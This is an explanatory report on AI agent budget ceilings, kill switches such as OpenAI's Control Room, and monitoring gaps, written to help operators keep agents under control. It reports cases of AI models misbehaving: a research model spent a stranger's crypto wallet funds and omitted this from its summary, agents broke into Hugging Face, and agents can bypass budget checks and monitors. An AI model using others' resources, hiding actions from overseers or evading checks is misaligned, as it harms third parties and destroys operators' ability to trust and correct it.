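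Khan reproduced this fault with three sub-agents that used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The budget was 60 thousandths of a cent, and each call cost 23. The program checked the budget before each call but had no lock. In each of 30 trials, all three calls went ahead and cost 69 thousandths of a cent in total. Four other versions, with either a lock or a separate allowance for each sub-agent, never exceeded the budget in 30 trials each.

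Khan wrote the faulty program for these trials, so they show how the fault works but not how often it happens in practice. The program failed only when three calls together cost more than the budget. With a budget of 100 units, the same code stayed within the limit. A developer who tests a new system with a large budget will therefore never see the problem.

For a single agent, a four-line counter using the same cost estimates also stayed within the ceiling in all 30 runs. Khan's much longer program is useful mainly for teams of agents. It is written in Rust, a programming language in which a value can have only one owner at a time, so the compiler rejects code that gives the same budget to two sub-agents. A correct lock in any other language gives the same result, but Rust catches the mistake before the program runs. Few existing projects can benefit from this, since none of the 21 in Khan's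 catalogue uses Rust.

Sub-agents also have to share one budget. If each had its own copy of a $10 ceiling, an agent could spend $100 by starting ten of them. Docker gives this as the reason for its design, in which agents that refer to the same named budget share its limit. A budget for the whole run covers all sub-agents and the model calls that summarise long conversations.

*Concordat* divides the money instead. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the software takes the sub-agent's allowance out of the parent's budget, so the two can't spend the same dollar. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could give a sub-agent minus $5 and end up with $5 more. The developers fixed this in the next version. Any system that lets agents divide budgets should reject negative amounts.

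Dividing the budget can leave money unused. In one of Khan's tests, each of the three sub-agents received 20 of the 60 units. The program needed to reserve 31 for a call, so it refused all three, although 60 units would have paid for two calls. A shared budget avoids this but favours the agents that ask first. In another of Khan's tests, four sub-agents sharing 5 cents got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. Ye and Tan suggest a compromise in which each agent gets an allowance, 10% to 15% of the total stays in reserve, and agents that finish early return what they haven't used.

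### What caution costs

A reservation has to cover the worst case, and most calls cost much less. Khan's simplest estimate uses the number of bytes in the request as an upper limit on its tokens, because each token takes up at least one byte and usually several. He doubles this figure for Anthropic's models because the provider adds its own text to the request, for example when it expands tool descriptions. Over 5,190 calls, the program reserved a median of 2.5 times the actual cost and a mean of 6.2 times.

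The program gets this money back after each call, but cannot use it in the meantime. If each call costs 10 cents but the program reserves 60, a $10 ceiling allows only 16 calls at the same time instead of 100, and the run ends as soon as less than 60 cents is left. In a trial with 40 small tasks and a ceiling of 5 cents, Khan's program completed 22 tasks and refused the other 18 with almost a fifth of the budget unspent. With a very small ceiling, it may refuse everything. In the half-cent test, it made no calls to the Claude model.

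Smaller reservations are safe only if they still cover the actual charges. A rougher estimator in the same half-cent test reserved too little, and the agent overspent by 68% with one provider and 53% with another. But some agents may not need the estimate doubled. In 75 runs of the retrying agent, no multiplier between 1 and 3 led to overspending, while the share of reserved money that the calls used fell from 60% to 30% as the multiplier rose. An operator can compare reservations with actual charges for a few weeks and lower the multiplier if the gap is always large.

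Counting the tokens exactly before each call reduces the reservation to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the actual cost. In Khan's measurements, the count took 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, which would add 47 to 87 seconds to a run of 50 steps. The delay hardly matters for an agent that works overnight, but a customer waiting for an answer would notice it.

Reasoning models leave a larger gap because they write hidden text to work through a problem before they answer, and providers charge for it. According to Khan, the hidden text can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer, and the maximum output setting doesn't limit it. If so, step 1 of the procedure no longer gives the highest possible cost of a call. Providers may define the setting differently, so an operator should check whether it covers the hidden text before relying on it.

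Khan recommends using the provider's separate limit on reasoning and adding the cost of that limit to every reservation. For example, a limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens at $15 per million adds about 1.5 cents per call. Limiting reasoning can make answers worse. Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles, and it solved 70% without extended reasoning and 86% with a medium amount, which averaged 1,519 tokens. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because the runs without it had a shorter time limit and timed out more often.

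Step 5 depends on the provider's usage report, which is sometimes incomplete. Khan simulated a provider that reported only part of the actual usage. When it reported half, 666 of 1,000 runs exceeded the ceiling, and the average overshoot across all runs was 14% of the ceiling. When it reported a fifth, every run exceeded the ceiling, and the average overshoot was 138%. Comparing the total with the true bill after every three calls reduced that average to 23%, but real billing data usually arrives too late for this. A simpler protection is to skip step 5 and treat each reservation as the final charge, though the agent then gets fewer calls out of its budget.

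### Telling the agent its budget

A program can also tell the agent how much of its budget is left, to encourage the model to use less. Ye and Tan call this soft enforcement. It depends on the model's compliance, and they cite earlier research in which models often exceeded a tight budget stated in their instructions. In hard enforcement, an outside program adds up what the agent has used after each action and stops the agent at the limit, whatever the model writes.

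The Agent Contracts system combines the two. A contract sets out the agent's task, the tools it may use, the conditions for success, and limits on resources such as tokens, calls and time. The run ends when the agent reaches any of these limits.

In the main experiment, one agent wrote code and a second agent tested it and approved it or asked for changes. The pair attempted 70 programming problems twice, once with a contract and once without. With the contract, they had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds per problem, and they received regular messages about what was left. Without it, they had up to six rounds, no token limit and no messages. Average token use was 90% lower with the contract, at 3,461 instead of 34,606. The agents solved 37 problems with the contract and 42 without it. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but 70 problems are too few to rule out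 a real loss of quality.

The token ceiling can't explain the saving. On average, the runs under contract used only 7% of their 50,000 tokens, and they varied so little that none can have reached the ceiling. The saving must come from the limit on rounds, the messages about the budget, or both. Every run under contract had both, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The runs without a contract had a standard deviation of about 73,000 tokens, twice their average, so a few huge runs probably account for much of the difference. A limit on rounds might have cut those short without any messages.

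The clearest test of hard enforcement came in a second experiment, in which three agents worked in sequence to research 50 topics. The program halted one runaway agent, but only after it had used 56,000 tokens, 40% over its allowance of 40,000, because the program checked consumption after each action. Telling an agent its budget may save money and takes almost no effort, but enforcing the ceiling requires a check that runs before each call and doesn't depend on the model.

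### Where to put the check

The easiest place for the check is the agent's own code. The developer knows which task each call belongs to and can set a limit for each task. But the developer may forget to send one kind of call through the check. An agent that can run commands and read the provider's key could also bypass the check by calling the provider directly.

A framework can build the check into the loop that runs every agent, so developers don't have to remember to add it. But the check covers only agents that the framework runs itself. Docker's budgets, for instance, don't apply when Docker Agent hands work to an external agent program.

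A gateway is a server that receives all model calls from a company's agents and forwards them to the providers. If only the gateway has the providers' keys, the agents can't bypass it. It can also enforce one budget across several providers, which no single provider can do. Gateways differ in when they check the budget. *Budgets, Rate Limits*, part of the manual for the widely used gateway LiteLLM, describes a test with a tiny budget in which the first request should succeed and the second should fail. LiteLLM compares the budget with spending it has already recorded, so spending can exceed the budget.

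Another gateway, Hadrian, reserves an estimated cost in one indivisible step before the request and adjusts it afterwards, according to Hadrian's *Budget Enforcement*. This prevents the fault with the ten sub-agents only if the estimate is high enough, and Hadrian's default is a flat 10 cents. A request with 200,000 input tokens at $4 per million costs at least 80 cents, so ten at once would reserve $1 and cost at least $8.

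Busy gateways run as several copies, which need a common total for the same reason sub-agents do. Before version 1.109.0, copies of LiteLLM without a shared data store each kept their own record of the budget periods for individual models. They now share that record through a database, but a budget period opened by one copy can take about 20 seconds to reach another.

The provider's own limit is the hardest to get around, because every call to the model passes through the provider's servers. It is also the coarsest, because providers usually set limits for an account or project rather than a single run, and they can't see what the agent spends elsewhere. Khan recommends using it as an outer limit, with a finer check inside. For most companies, this means using a gateway or framework that reserves money for each run, and setting a higher provider limit in case that check fails.

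### What current limits do

Ye and Tan compared eight agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google's ADK, and found that all of them had built-in step limits and timeouts. Seven fully supported token limits, and LangGraph partially supported them. None had a built-in monetary budget. Several newer tools have one, but their settings behave very differently when the agent reaches the limit.

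| Setting | At the limit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | The run ends | They don't count money |
| Docker Agent: step limit | The user can choose to continue | A user may continue out of habit |
| Docker Agent: budget | The run ends after the current turn | A server restart sets the count to zero |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK: budget | The run ends with an error | Clearing the conversation restarts the budget |
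| Anthropic's hosted agents: session budget | The session stops | The user can't add it later |
| LiteLLM: hard budget | The gateway refuses further requests | One request can cross the limit |
| LiteLLM: soft budget | The gateway only warns | Spending continues |
| LiteLLM: budget fallback | Another model answers | Spending continues on that model |
| Hadrian: budget | The gateway refuses or warns, depending on the setting | The default reservation may be too low |
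| OpenAI: spend alert | The provider only warns | Spending continues |
| OpenAI: hard spend limit | The provider refuses requests | The customer has to switch it on |
| Google Cloud: alerts only | The provider only warns | Spending continues |
| Google Cloud: spend cap | The provider refuses new requests | It relies on estimated costs |

The distinction between LiteLLM's soft and hard budgets comes from a copy of its documentation on Mintlify. According to LiteLLM's guide to the fallback feature, once a key has used up its budget for one model, the gateway sends further requests to another model and returns no error. This keeps a service running and saves money if the second model is cheaper. The fallback is not a ceiling, though it is easy to mistake for one, because the agent continues unless some other limit stops it.

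For several of these limits, the period the budget covers is as important as the amount. Docker counts spending across all the messages in a session but keeps the count in memory, so a restart gives the agent a fresh budget even if it resumes the old conversation. The budget in the Agent SDK, which developers use to build agents on Claude, covers one call to the SDK, which can include many model calls. Anthropic notes that earlier spending in a resumed session doesn't count toward the budget. A program that resumes a conversation 20 times, with a $5 budget each time, can therefore spend $100, so its developer needs a separate total that survives each restart.

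The tools also differ in how they handle outdated or missing prices. The Agent SDK calculates costs from a bundled price list, and Anthropic warns that the result can differ from the bill if prices have changed or the installed version doesn't recognise the model. If Docker's software has no price for a model, it shows a warning and counts the model's cost as zero. An agent using that model can run up any bill without reaching a dollar limit, though a token limit would still stop it. For hosted agents, Anthropic doesn't start a session with a budget if any of the models lacks a public list price. Refusing to start is safer for an unattended agent, because the customer learns about the missing price before the agent has spent anything.

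## Stopping the agent once the limit is reached

When a budget ceiling blocks an agent's next model call, the agent can't choose another action, but anything it has already started continues. A script it launched keeps copying files, and a payment it ordered a second earlier still reaches the supplier. If the agent was editing a document when it ran out of budget, blocking its calls is enough. If it is doing damage, the operator has to cut it off in several places.

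In interim advice from 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on an AI agent immediately. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* reports that ending the AI process may not be enough for this. The NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and break its connection to the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice was issued after several incidents in which AI systems did things nobody had authorised, and that formal guidance will eventually replace it.

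### Where to cut the agent off

| Cut-off point | What ends | What can continue | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The loop on that computer | Scripts it started, sub-agents on other machines | Whoever runs the computer |
| Model output | New decisions by the model | The agent's program and any script that needs no model | The model provider, or whoever runs the gateway |
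| Credentials | New logins to the systems they open | Sessions already open, access through other keys | The administrator of each system |
| Network | Contact with other computers | Work on the agent's own machine, jobs already running elsewhere | The network or cloud administrator |
| Payments | New purchases | Everything that costs nothing, bills for earlier orders | The finance team, the bank or the card company |

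On most operating systems, a kill switch that ends only the agent's own process can leave programs the agent started still running. The NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that controls what they can reach. If the operator can shut down the whole sandbox, doing so ends every program inside it, but not a sub-agent on another machine.

Blocking the agent's calls to the model stops it from making new decisions on any machine, as long as all its calls go through the point where they are blocked. But if the agent has already started a script that deletes old files, the script will keep deleting them without the model until it finishes.

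Credentials take longer to deal with because an agent may hold many. The NCSC counts keys, access grants and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything a faulty or hijacked agent could affect. Some systems check a key only at login, so a session can stay open after its key stops working. The NCSC therefore recommends giving credentials the shortest practical lifetime. It also suggests using a proxy that adds credentials to the agent's requests without showing them to the agent. An operator can then cut off the agent's access to every system behind the proxy from one place.

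If several agents share one account, revoking its credentials stops them all, so staff may hesitate to do it when an alarm may be false. The NCSC's remedy is to give each agent a separate identity (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*).

The effect of cutting the network depends on how the agent was connected. The NCSC describes four levels of restriction. At level 1 the agent can reach the whole internet, at level 2 only an approved list of destinations, and at level 3 only the service that runs its model. At level 4 it has no outside connection, and the model runs inside the sandbox. Cutting the network at level 3 also ends the agent's loop, because the agent loses its model. At level 4 there is no connection to cut, so the operator has to end the process or switch off the machine.

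Freezing a payment card blocks new purchases, but the company still owes money for what the agent has already ordered. The agent that ran up $6,531 on rented servers would have kept adding to the debt even if the card had been frozen, at least until the cloud provider closed the account.

In an emergency, a sensible order is to cut the model connection and the network first, because that covers everything in the sandbox at once, and then revoke credentials. Ending the process can wait until someone has saved the agent's memory and temporary files for the investigation, unless the process is doing harm on that machine. The five cut-off points may belong to five different people, so responders should have all the contact details, including the bank's emergency number, before an incident. Where possible, one command should trigger the first few cuts together.

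### OpenAI's Control Room

OpenAI runs research jobs on many computers, with code that individual researchers write and change. On 9 November 2026, the company announced a system that stops these jobs by cutting off their model output, which OpenAI's *Control Room* describes. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. A researcher starts a job, such as a training experiment or a test of a model. The job's code registers with Control Room, names an approved safety case (a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run) and receives an identifier.
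2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, its code sends a request with this identifier to the server that runs the model.
3. The server asks Control Room whether the job still has permission. If it does, the server produces the output.
4. When a person or a monitoring program orders a stop, Control Room marks the identifier as stopped.
5. The next time the server asks about that identifier, Control Room denies permission and the server refuses the request.

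A job may use several models on many servers. A single order cuts off its access to all of them because every request from the job carries the same identifier.

Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that OpenAI runs the check in the model servers because it considers the research code too scattered and changeable to hold a critical safeguard. The servers run a small amount of uniform code, so OpenAI can add the check there once and cover every job, including experiments whose researchers forgot to build in a stop.

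Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI measures this delay from when Control Room receives the order until "further progress is no longer possible", as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. The delay occurs because the system handles so many requests that it caches recent permissions for a short time instead of looking up each one again. If it caches a permission for 30 seconds at 12:00:00 and someone stops the job at 12:00:01, the server can keep answering the job's requests for another 29 seconds. In that time, a job with 1,000 agents, each calling the model every ten seconds, could make about 2,900 more calls. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

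If Control Room goes down, the servers refuse all requests, so the system fails closed. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian-language report, says this applies to attacks on the service as well as faults. At the time of the report, the rule covered research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. An outage therefore interrupts a lot of research, which gives OpenAI a strong reason to keep the service running. The company also checks constantly for models running outside the system, because Control Room can't stop a server that never requests its permission.

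The job's own code keeps running after a stop. It can still execute scripts, use its credentials and send data over any connection it has. It could also get output from a model that OpenAI doesn't control, and in September 2026 one of the company's agents reached an outside chatbot during training. Control Room therefore needs network restrictions alongside it, as in the NCSC's advice. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI has separate means of taking down the models it serves to customers.

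CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no independent test results for the system. OpenAI also has not said how many jobs the system has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms. The design is sound in theory, but the 35-second figure comes from OpenAI itself.

Most companies don't run model servers, so they can't copy this design exactly. They can put a similar check in the gateway that forwards their agents' calls, or buy a product such as MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch. If an agent's tool requests also pass through the gateway, a switch there can block those too, which Control Room's check on model output doesn't do. An agent with a connection that doesn't pass through the gateway can bypass the switch, just as it can bypass a budget check.

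### How much happens before the stop takes effect

A stop has three delays. Someone or something has to detect the problem, then decide to stop the agent, and then the stop has to take effect. If the agent causes harm at a steady rate, the total is

exposure = *r* × (*D* + *C* + *E*)

where *r* is the loss or number of actions per minute, *D* is the time to detect the problem, *C* the time to decide, and *E* the time for the stop to take effect.

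Suppose a customer service agent starts paying refunds to people who aren't owed any. It pays four a minute at $25 each, so *r* is $100 a minute. The company notices after three hours, when an accountant queries the totals. The manager takes 20 minutes to decide to stop the agent, and the switch takes 35 seconds to work. The table shows how much various improvements would save.

| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Taking effect | Loss |
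|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 180 min | 20 min | 35 s | $20,058 |
| Instant switch | 180 min | 20 min | 0 s | $20,000 |
| Automatic decision | 180 min | 0 min | 35 s | $18,058 |
| Alarm after 10 minutes | 10 min | 20 min | 35 s | $3,058 |
| Alarm after 10 minutes, automatic decision | 10 min | 0 min | 35 s | $1,058 |

The instant switch saves $58 and the earlier alarm saves $17,000, so a company in this position should pay for an automatic check of refund totals before it buys a faster switch.

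OpenAI's procedure has a similar imbalance when people decide whether to stop a job. If staff use the full 30 minutes allowed to rule out a false alarm, Control Room's 35 seconds are less than 2% of the delay after the alert. The switch's speed matters much more when a monitor triggers it automatically. According to The Insider, a second model monitors the training of all OpenAI's most advanced models and can trigger Control Room to stop a job. If that monitor took five seconds to detect a problem and trigger the switch, an instant switch would cut the total delay from 40 seconds to five.

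A ceiling that reserves money before each call cuts the time needed to detect overspending and decide to stop it to almost nothing, because the check does both before the money is spent. It does not detect other kinds of harm, so the agent can continue causing them until the budget runs out. If the refund agent spends 5 cents a minute on model calls and has a $20 ceiling, it can run for 400 minutes and pay out $40,000 in refunds. The ceiling is a poor limit on refunds, but without it there would be no limit if nobody checked the totals.

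Where the software checks for a stop also affects *E*. Some agent programs check for a stop order only between steps, so the order waits until the current step ends. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a median of 48.3 seconds for one turn with a real provider, which is longer than Control Room's maximum delay. A tool that runs for an hour would make the wait far longer unless the program can interrupt it.

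The NCSC suggests running experiments during office hours at first, then extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. This helps staff detect problems and decide what to do sooner while they are still learning how the agent behaves. In a statement after the incidents of summer 2026, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". The formula *r* × *D* holds only if harm builds up steadily. It does not work for an agent that deletes a database in its first second, because all the harm is done before anyone can detect it.

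### Actions that a stop can't undo

An agent that pays a company's suppliers might have a $10 ceiling for model calls. With $9.96 of that spent, it orders an $8,400 payment to a printing firm, and the bank accepts the order. The agent needs one more model call to mark the invoice as paid, but that call would cost 8 cents, so the ceiling blocks it.

The ceiling has kept model spending below $10, but the agent has already sent the $8,400. Ending the process or revoking the agent's access to the bank won't reverse the payment. The company's books still show the invoice as unpaid, so if someone restarts the agent at three o'clock with a fresh budget, it may pay the printer again.

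The program could have prevented this by checking the budget before it sent the payment. With only 4 cents left, it couldn't pay for the call that records the result, so it shouldn't have sent the payment. A program should reserve enough money for an irreversible action and for recording it, and do neither if the budget can't cover both. Large payments also need a person's approval in advance, which the NCSC calls having a "human in the loop". Because the approval comes before any harm, it doesn't depend on how quickly someone reacts.

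To prevent the second payment, the program can record the payment under a unique number before sending it. If the run stops before the result arrives, whoever resumes the work can look up that number at the bank rather than guess whether the payment went through. Some payment services also recognise a repeated number and ignore the second order.

Staged commitment gives a stop something to cancel. The agent prepares the payment, and a separate program holds it for a set time before sending it. If the stop also cancels everything in the queue, the number of actions that become final is

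*r* × (*D* + *C* + *E* − *H*)

where *H* is the holding time, or zero if *H* is longer than the three delays together. In the refund example with an alarm after ten minutes, the delays add up to just under 31 minutes. A hold of 20 minutes would reduce the loss from $3,058 to $1,058, and a hold of 31 minutes would reduce it to nothing. Customers can usually wait half an hour for a refund, but a hold is no use for urgent work. It also fails if the agent can release its own payments.

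The operator needs a procedure for reversing actions that have already become final, which may mean asking the bank to return money, restoring a backup, or sending a correction to customers who got the wrong email. Reversal often works only partly. A bank may be unable to recover money that the recipient has already withdrawn, and customers may already have read the wrong email. The procedure should state who carries it out and how quickly they must act. That person also needs their own credentials, because if only the agent's account can recall payments, revoking its access also prevents the operator from recalling them.

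It isn't always obvious which actions need this treatment. Heaton notes that fetching a web page can confirm something or trigger a password reset, so an agent with read-only access can still make changes. An operator therefore has to ask what each request does on the system that receives it.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) puts reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency, in a passage quoted by AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*. The Directorate's guidance also tells organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, since the alternatives may be less risky. For example, a company that pays a supplier the same amount every month can use a standing order.

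### Halting at once or slowing down

An operator who receives an alarm can stop the agent immediately, let it continue while someone investigates, or slow it down. OpenAI's 30-minute rule allows an activity to continue during the investigation. Whether that is wise depends on how often the alarms are accurate and how much harm the agent can do in the meantime.

Suppose one alarm in ten is real, and pausing the agent for half an hour costs $50 in lost work. Over ten alarms, pausing first wastes $450 on the nine false ones, so it is worthwhile if half an hour of real trouble costs more than that. The refund agent loses $3,000 in half an hour, so the company should pause it first and investigate afterwards.

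In this example, slowing the agent to a tenth of its speed is worse than pausing it. Compared with a pause, slowing saves $5 on each false alarm, or $45 in total, but costs $300 on the real one. When harm and completed work both rise in proportion to speed, a middle speed is never better than both pausing and running at full speed.

Slowing an agent makes sense when a delay would do much less harm than an outage. Customers may put up with answers that take a minute instead of ten seconds but complain loudly if the service disappears. AWS's advice to slow busy agents when a daily budget runs low fits this case. An agent that may be doing damage should be stopped, because even a slow agent can delete a database.

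A sudden halt can also cause damage. If an agent is moving customer records between two databases, stopping it halfway through a record may leave that record in both databases or in neither. The operator can instead let the agent finish the current record, stop it from starting another, and force it to end if it is still running after a minute. This is a good default for a budget stop, but a bad one if an attacker may have taken over the agent, because the attacker could keep using it for up to a minute.

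The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI is working towards graded responses, with fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. OpenAI has used a much broader stop when it didn't yet understand a problem. Right after the break-in at Hugging Face, it paused runs in its research clusters that used its most advanced models and could execute code. A stop this broad also halts harmless runs, but staff don't first have to work out which ones are dangerous.

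### Handing over the work and resuming it

After a budget stop, someone has to work out what the agent finished and what it left half done. Bhardwaj and colleagues make this easier by reserving part of the budget for a written handover after a hard stop. Their program enforces the ceiling during attempts as well as between them.

If a model writes the handover, the size of the reserve depends on the length of the conversation, because the model has to read it all again. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, a 1,000-token handover costs about 22 cents after a conversation of 50,000 tokens and 62 cents after one of 150,000. A fixed reserve of 50 cents would therefore be enough early in the run and too small later. The program can instead recalculate the reserve before each call. With *h* as the cost of a handover after that call, the earlier rule for reservations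 becomes

*S* + *H* + *e* + *h* ≤ *B*

where the other letters have the same meaning as in that rule, so *H* is not the holding time here. The agent should have no tools during the handover, so that it can write but can't act.

A good handover lists the finished work, the remaining work, and any action whose result is still unknown, such as the payment to the printer. An emergency stop should not allow a final model call, because the operator no longer trusts the agent. The agent's program therefore needs to save its progress throughout the run. An ordinary program can then put together a basic handover from the saved files and the log.

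Operators can also use the log to check what the agent claims to have done. Bhardwaj and colleagues built a system that keeps a permanent record of the result of every check on the agent's work. Each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone edits an earlier entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Their verification tool distinguishes an edited record from one whose last line is incomplete because the run was interrupted, which is useful after a sudden stop.

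Even a reliable log may not show the cause of a problem. While preparing their paper, Bhardwaj and colleagues had an agent that used up all its attempts on every run. The limit worked each time, but nothing in the log showed that the agent's process was returning empty output. Raising the limit would only have allowed more empty attempts.

For the same reason, a stopped agent shouldn't restart automatically. Many companies use software that restarts any program that ends unexpectedly, and this software can treat a budget stop as a crash. Stopping the agent should therefore also save a permanent "stopped" record, which the software must check before restarting anything. Machine builders in the European Union follow the same principle. Releasing an emergency-stop button may allow a machine to be restarted, but must not restart it.

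A named person should then decide whether the agent may continue. The NCSC recommends putting named people or groups in charge of agent activity. For a small budget overrun, this person can be the user who started the task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that watches the whole course of an agent's work and can pause a session. It alerts the user, who can resume the session if the alarm was false. This is quick, but the user wants the task finished and so may be too willing to call an alarm false. If the agent has already caused harm outside its task, someone else should decide.

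OpenAI paused internal access to the long-running model described in that post after the model failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. Before restoring access, the company built new tests from those failures, trained the model further, added the monitor and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity, but it still restored only limited access.

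A company with a single agent can do the same on a smaller scale. Before the refund agent resumes, the person in charge could replay the requests that led to the wrong refunds, using a simulated payment tool. If the agent repeats the mistake, the company finds out without losing more money. If it handles the requests correctly, it can go back to work with a low limit on refunds for the first day.

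## How stops fail when the monitoring is faulty

Cutting an agent off quickly helps only if the meter or monitor triggers the stop in time. Either can be wrong for weeks without anyone noticing, because the readings from a meter that misses half the spending look much like accurate ones.

| Fault | Symptom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Late data | Spending looks flat while the agent is busy, then jumps | Count usage on the spot and use the bill as a check |
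| Wrong prices or token counts | The meter and the bill differ | Compare them daily, and refuse models without a known price |
| Counter reset by a restart | A total falls in the middle of a budget period | Store the total permanently |
| Activity outside the meter's view | Charges or log entries that match no recorded run | Get the list of activity from somewhere other than the meter |
| A meter the agent can write to | Gaps or edits in the record | Run the meter under an account the agent can't use |
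| An alert connected to nothing | Alerts arrive and the agent continues | Make the alert start the stop |
| A meter that dies silently | The readings stop changing | Require a regular signal from the meter |

### Late data

Amazon says AWS Budgets updates its figures up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. Microsoft says cost data for its Azure cloud takes 8 to 24 hours to become available. Azure compares budgets with that data every 24 hours, so a charge could take two days to trigger an alert. Google Cloud's delay, mentioned earlier, is similar.

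The agent that rented five large servers from AWS spent about $272 an hour. Suppose its operator had set an automatic stop at $500, using billing data that arrives 12 hours late. The agent would have passed $500 in under two hours but kept running for about 14, spending roughly $3,770. The overshoot is the spending rate times the delay. A lower threshold wouldn't have helped much, because even a stop at $1 would have allowed more than $3,200 in spending.

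For model calls, the remedy is to count tokens as they are used and multiply by the price. Rented servers are harder to track because the agent may order them in a place the meter doesn't cover, so it is better to cap the rate of spending. If the cloud account limits the agent to renting $10 worth of servers an hour, a 12-hour delay costs at most $120.

Behaviour monitoring can be delayed too. OpenAI and Anthropic review their internal coding agents' work only after a session ends, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), which summarises an analysis by researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI. At Anthropic, the risk score can arrive after someone has merged the agent's code into the company's software. A score this late can't stop the session, though it still helps staff find and undo the damage.

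### Wrong prices and lost counts

If a company moves its agents to a model that costs twice as much and nobody updates the price list, a $20 ceiling allows $40 of spending on every run. The display never shows more than $20. A ceiling on tokens as well as money limits the overspending.

An operator can find this fault by comparing the meter with the provider's bill each day. The kind of difference usually points to the cause. If the token counts agree but the charges don't, a price is wrong. If the number of calls agrees but the bill has more tokens, the meter is undercounting them, perhaps because it leaves out a model's hidden reasoning. If the bill has more calls than the meter, some calls are bypassing the meter.

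Behaviour monitors have a similar problem when a company introduces a new model. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that the monitor keeps applying rules based on the old model's behaviour until someone updates them. There is no bill to check the monitor against, so people have to review a sample of the new model's sessions themselves.

A restart can erase a correct count, as it does with Docker's budgets. If a program with a $20 ceiling crashes each time it has spent $15, and another program restarts it every hour, it will spend $360 a day without ever reaching the ceiling. This pattern is realistic because a conversation that grows until the program runs out of memory tends to crash it at about the same point each time.

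The program should save each reservation to permanent storage before making the call, and read back the total spent when it restarts. If the stored total is missing, the program should refuse calls until somebody restores it. Programmers often let a missing number default to zero, which would give the agent a full budget when nobody knows how much it has spent. An alarm that goes off when the total drops partway through a budget period is an easy way to catch this mistake.

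### Activity outside the meter's view

An operator's spending monitor can miss purchases made with someone else's money. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its research models had paid for part of a task from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task* explains that the model had to install programs on a test network that charges fees, but nobody had given it a wallet with funds. After failing to get free test tokens, it checked 362 wallet addresses and used one that could cover the fee. In its recorded reasoning, the model questioned whether this was ethical, then decided that the funds were effectively abandoned. It left the spending out of its final summary.

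The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* reports that OpenAI found the 26 June incident only on 25 September, during a review of earlier activity. The financial loss was negligible because the testnet tokens have no market value. A ceiling on the model's calls would not have counted the fee, and OpenAI would never have received a bill for it. Someone who checked the work by reading the model's summary would also have missed it.

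An agent's account of its own work is generally a poor record to check that work against. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers warn that a person reviewing an agent's code also gets the agent's explanation of what it did, and tends to accept it. For payments, it is better to start from the bank, cloud account or network records and match each entry to a run. Any entry that matches no run needs an explanation. This check would miss a payment from a stranger's wallet if the operator looked only at its own accounts, so the network log matters most in a case like OpenAI's.

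OpenAI says it monitors around 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews about 30 minutes later. At that rate, about a thousand in every million sessions would go unmonitored. Those sessions probably aren't a random sample. A session is more likely to escape monitoring if someone set it up in an unusual way, and unusual sessions may be the ones that most need monitoring.

The figure also covers only coding agents, so it is little evidence of how well OpenAI monitors other kinds of work. Help Net Security published the figure in June 2026, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week later, and its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

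OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring now covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model receives rewards for good results) for the most advanced models, as well as internal use of OpenAI's coding agent. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the monitoring covered "most internal and external deployment settings", including all internal deployments that use tools. The company doesn't say what share of settings remains uncovered.

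Cost is one reason for gaps in monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds 20% to the computing needed to run it. A company on a tight budget may monitor only part of its agents' work, which is defensible if the unmonitored agents are the ones that can do the least harm.

Calculating a monitor's coverage requires an independent count of all activity. If the provider's bill lists 1,000,000 calls and the monitor recorded 998,000, coverage is 99.8%. Taking both numbers from the monitor's own log would always give 100%, because the log omits any calls the monitor missed.

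### A meter the agent can write to

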